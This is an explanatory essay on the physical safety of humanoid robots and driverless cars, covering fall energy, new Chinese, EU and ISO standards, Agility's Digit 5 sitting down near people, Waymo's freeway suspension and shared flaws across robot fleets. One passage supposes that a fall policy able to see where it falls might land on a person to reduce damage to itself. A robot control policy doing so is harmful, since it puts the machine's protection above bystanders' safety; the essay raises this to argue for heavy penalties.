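Developers often find out what their simulator leaves out only when the real robot has trouble. *AGILE* (2026), which moved five humanoid skills from simulation to hardware, names inaccurate models of motors and ground contact among the main causes of failure during development. In *HuMBLE* (2026), a Unitree G1 walked well in simulation but held its ankles so stiffly on hardware that it often stumbled when a foot landed at an unusual angle. The developers then added rough ground to the simulator, but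 only from halfway through training, so that the policy could first learn the intended style of movement on flat ground.

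## Machines whose mistakes can injure other people

When a toddler loses its balance, it is usually the one who gets hurt. It is often the lightest and weakest person in the room, so bumping into an adult does little harm. A humanoid robot or a driverless car may be the heaviest thing nearby, so its mistakes can injure people who gain nothing from its learning. Protecting the machine doesn't necessarily protect them, because a padded robot could fall without damage and still injure a child it lands on.

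### Energy that lands on someone else

The table compares the kinetic energy, ½*mv*², of four bodies at ordinary speeds, assuming a car of 2 tonnes.

| Body | Mass | Speed | Kinetic energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infant walking | 10 kg | 0.5 m/s | 1.25 J |
| PM01 humanoid walking | 42 kg | 1 m/s | 21 J |
| Adult walking | 70 kg | 1.3 m/s | 59 J |
| Car in town | 2,000 kg | 13.9 m/s (50 km/h) | 193,000 J |

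The humanoid has less energy than a walking adult, but it can release up to 309 joules more by toppling over.

How much of the energy injures someone depends partly on whether they can move. When a body of mass $m$ and speed $v$ runs into a stationary body of mass $M$ and the two move on together, the energy left to deform them is

$$E = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{mM}{m+M}\,v^2.$$

If the PM01 walks into a standing infant at 1 metre per second, about 4 of the robot's 21 joules of kinetic energy go into the collision. The infant is pushed backwards at 0.8 metres per second and probably falls over. If the infant is against a wall and can't move away, all 21 joules can go into the collision. The worst case is the robot toppling onto an infant on the floor.

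Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner, warned in a 2025 essay that a humanoid robot's attempt to keep its balance can make its fall more dangerous. Most humanoids balance by using powerful motors to move stiff legs very quickly. The legs get rid of the extra energy by pushing against the ground if the robot recovers, but if it falls anyway, the metal legs keep swinging and hit whatever is in their way.

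Brooks also warns against judging full-sized humanoids by how safe half-sized ones feel. Doubling every length multiplies the mass by eight, so a limb moving at the same speed has eight times the energy. A fall releases 16 times the energy, because the heavier robot also falls from twice the height. He advises people to stay at least 3 metres from a full-sized walking robot.

Some ways of protecting a robot make it more dangerous to others. Wang and colleagues point out that stronger or thicker parts add mass, so the robot hits harder. In their drop tests, bare joints visibly damaged a concrete floor, but joints with soft padding did not. A protective fall policy could also endanger people, because they are softer than concrete and a robot that could see where it was falling might land on someone to reduce the damage to itself. Its designers would have to penalize hitting a person separately,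 and much more heavily than damage to the robot.

### What the new standards require

China's first six national standards for humanoid robots take effect on 1 April 2027. Five set technical requirements and the sixth covers testing in simulation. They recommend a top speed of 0.5 metres per second near people, about half an adult's strolling pace, according to *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (Beijing Daily 北京日报, 2026). The newspaper calls this limit a safety red line, but the trade site RFID世界网, in *首批六项人形机器人国标发布* (2026), describes the standards as recommended, which means they aren't mandatory.

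At that speed, a person has twice as long to step aside as at 1 metre per second, and the upright PM01 has only about 5 joules of kinetic energy. Like speed limits during training, the lower speed does little about falls.

The standards also require the robot to update its joint and posture readings at least 200 times a second and to recalculate its whole-body movement at least every 20 milliseconds. Faster control should make falls rarer. But Beijing Daily's account, based on an interview with the head of standards at the centre that led drafting of the motion-control part, includes no limit on how often a robot may fall or how hard it may land on someone.

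The same centre's Tiangong Ultra robot won a 100-metre race in 2026 in 8.64 seconds, an average of 11.6 metres per second. A 42 kg robot at that speed would have about 2,800 joules of kinetic energy, so it is very important that a fast robot reliably slows down near people.

Zhou and Zhang (周 and 张, 2026), in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, report that China's industry ministry is consulting from 3 to 9 December 2026 on plans for mandatory standards, including one for the mechanical safety of humanoids. They add that humanoids are quickly entering elderly care and childcare, where the people nearby are least able to get out of the way. The consultation is about which standards to write, so any requirements for falls have yet to be written.

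The international standard for legged robots announced in September 2026 deals with performance. Wu (吴, 2026), in *中国牵头制定！全球首个腿式机器人国际标准发布*, describes tests of how well robots handle stairs, slopes and obstacles, perceive their surroundings, and make decisions. These tests should identify robots that walk well only on flat floors. Wu mentions no test of what happens to people nearby when a robot falls, and a robot that rarely falls on stairs could still badly injure someone below it.

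The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, includes a general requirement that machinery be stable enough not to overturn or fall. A manufacturer can meet this for a lathe by bolting it to the floor, but a humanoid has to keep moving to stay up. Manufacturers would normally rely on a *harmonised standard*, which the EU recognises as a way of showing that a machine meets the law, but no such standard yet fully describes how to make a walking humanoid safe. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) summarises a guide that examined five relevant international texts and found that none had been published.

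The closest standard is a draft, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. It covers machines that need active control to balance and "could become unstable in the absence of power", so falling is central to it. According to the original ISO proposal, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes such robots, and the standard for industrial robots doesn't address the risks of moving around. But the draft applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. A separate standard for service robots covers homes, and its new edition is awaiting final approval.

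A study group from the engineering association IEEE (2025) found that most robot standards are written for machines that are fixed in place or stay upright without active balancing. The group called for ways to measure stability and for standards on how robots respond to a fall, according to The Robot Report. Until these measures and standards exist, buyers have no agreed way to compare how dangerous two humanoid robots are when they fall.

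### A robot that sits down when someone approaches

The usual way to make a machine safe in an emergency is to cut its power, but a two-legged robot without power falls over. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes this problem in an earlier version of Digit, the American company's warehouse humanoid. That version relied on a safety controller outside its body and fell when it lost contact with it, "creating new risks". Brooks writes that he was far too close to a Digit when it fell a few years ago, and hasn't dared go near a walking one since.

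Agility then put a safety computer inside the robot and changed how it stops, so that the motors now lose power only after Digit has come to a controlled stop. The company still judged this insufficient for working around people, so it kept all its deployed robots behind physical barriers.

In September 2026, Agility unveiled Digit 5, which it designed to work without barriers. According to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), the robot uses sensors to detect people and stops or sits down if necessary. It also gives visible and audible signals before it moves. In a promotional video, it drops to its knees as someone comes round a corner. Tangermann's *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (2026) likens this to cowering.

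Sitting down reduces the energy a robot could release if it later fell. If the PM01 lowered its centre of mass from 75 cm to 35 cm, the most it could release by falling would drop from 309 joules to 144. A seated robot on a broad base is also unlikely to tip over and release even that much. Unlike a protective fall policy, sitting down doesn't depend on predicting a fall, and once the robot is seated, it can lose power safely.

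It does depend on seeing the person in time. Suppose a robot of height $L$ could fall on anyone within that distance, a person approaches at speed $v$, and the robot takes a time $t$ to detect them and sit down. It must detect them at a distance of at least

$$D = L + vt.$$

For a robot 1.75 metres tall, a person walking at 1.5 metres per second and a total time of 2 seconds, $D$ is 4.75 metres. A person who comes round a corner 2 metres away would be within range of a fall in less than a fifth of a second. The robot would then be lowering itself with somebody beside it, possibly while holding a load. Digit 5 can carry about 23 kg, and a load that heavy falling one metre would release another 220 joules.

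The approach therefore seems sound for a factory, where managers can keep sight lines clear and train staff, although a robot on a busy aisle might spend much of its day sitting. It would be less useful in a home. A robot that helps someone out of bed has to stand close to them and may have to bear their weight, so it could not do its job if it sat down whenever they approached.

There is also little evidence yet about how well it works. Claims Journal reports that Agility's robots have logged more than 65,000 hours, but behind barriers. Even if they had worked those hours without barriers and injured no one, the rule of three would put the 95% upper limit on the injury rate at about one per 22,000 hours, or one per eleven years of full-time work. Claims Journal also reports that legged humanoids remain a bigger risk near people than similar robots on wheels.

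Agility plans to move from factories to shops and hospitals and eventually to homes, and to require stronger evidence of safety at each stage. This order suits the company commercially because its customers are in industry, but it is also sensible, since people in factories are the easiest to train and to keep at a distance.

### Waymo's permitted roads

Driverless cars mix much more with the public. Waymo's cars are a useful case because the company and its regulators have to decide where a machine with imperfect judgement may go, even though the cars do not learn by trying risky manoeuvres on the road.

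On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's robotaxis from freeways, Fortune reported that month in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says that nobody was hurt and that none of its cars hit anything. It then paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year, but its cars continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

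Like the safe set in SafeOpt, a permitted area can grow as evidence accumulates. The freeway pause shows that it must also be able to shrink. Removing freeways considerably lowers the possible harm, since a 2-tonne car at 105 km/h has about 850,000 joules of kinetic energy, more than four times as much as at 50 km/h. But a pause works only if the machine can stop or has somewhere safer to operate.

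The same Fortune article reports Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, which found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have been. Waymo made this comparison itself, but the difference is large and measured over many miles. It is good evidence that a very heavy machine can be safer around people than one driven by a human, mainly by avoiding collisions, since no amount of padding would make a car at town speed harmless.

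The average is much weaker evidence about rare situations. Construction closures on freeways must account for a tiny share of the 270 million miles, so the cars could handle them badly without much effect on the total. Deaths are also hard to compare, because only a little over one person dies per 100 million miles driven on American roads. Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (November 2026) that one of the two recalls still had no fix.

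### Who accepts the risk

An infant who tries to climb a step takes most of the risk and gets most of the benefit. With a robot, the owner may benefit from faster learning while a passer-by breaks a leg. If a single reward combined the owner's gain with the passer-by's injury, a large enough gain would justify any injury.

Designers can avoid this by measuring injuries to other people separately and giving them their own limit, just as harmless and catastrophic falls have separate limits. But the machine's owner is poorly placed to set that limit, because other people suffer the injuries.

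Societies routinely accept some injuries to third parties in exchange for convenience, as they do by allowing cars. A ban on every machine that might hurt a bystander would also block machines that prevent injuries. Waymo's record is a strong reason to let its cars drive, but it doesn't entitle the company to cause further injuries as long as the total stays below what human drivers would cause. Suppose human drivers would have caused 100 injury crashes where the driverless cars cause 18. If the company then ran risky experiments on public roads that caused 50 more, the total would be only 68, but few people would accept that as a justification for the experiments.

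The public should therefore decide whether to make this trade, usually through a regulator. California withdrew its permission even though Waymo reported no injuries, so the company's good average did not decide the outcome.

### The same mistake in ten thousand robots

When one infant misjudges a staircase, other infants are unaffected. But a company may run the same policy on every robot it sells, so they would all share any flaw in it. The fleets are already large. Robotics and Automation News (2026) reports that the Chinese company Agibot produced its 10,000th humanoid in March 2026, doubling its total in three months.

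Suppose a policy has a flaw that makes a robot injure someone once every 100,000 hours of operation. One robot working eight hours a day would injure someone about once in 34 years, but a fleet of 10,000 would injure about 0.8 people a day. If engineers needed 30 days to find and fix the flaw, the fleet would injure about 24 more people in the meantime.

Copying the policy makes errors coincide but doesn't raise the average number of injuries, since 10,000 different policies with the same error rate would cause just as many. A faulty update could make every robot fall on the same day, and an unusual situation could cause every machine that encounters it to fail. Several Waymo cars entered the same closure, as one would expect from copies of one driver.

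But robots in a fleet can also share what they learn, whereas infants can't copy another infant's sense of balance. If 10,000 robots each had to injure someone before learning to avoid the mistake, there would eventually be 10,000 injuries. With a shared correction, there are about 25, counting the first. Sharing leads to fewer injuries as long as the correction arrives before the typical robot would have made the error itself, which in this example would take 34 years.

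The advantage depends on the company noticing the error, finding its cause and fixing it without introducing another. In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (Koetsier, 2026), Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit argues that robots need to learn from every failure, and that humanoid makers are about a decade behind driverless-car companies in building the systems to do it. His company has an interest in selling such services, but the arithmetic supports his emphasis on speed, since cutting the delay from 30 days to three would reduce the repeat injuries from 24 to about two.

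Companies can also release a new policy to a few robots first. With 100 robots, the flaw in the example would take an average of 125 days to appear, so a trial of a week or two would catch common errors but miss this one. Near misses happen more often than injuries, so they give an earlier warning. Waymo took its whole fleet off the freeways after a few cars drove into a closed construction zone, before anyone was hurt.
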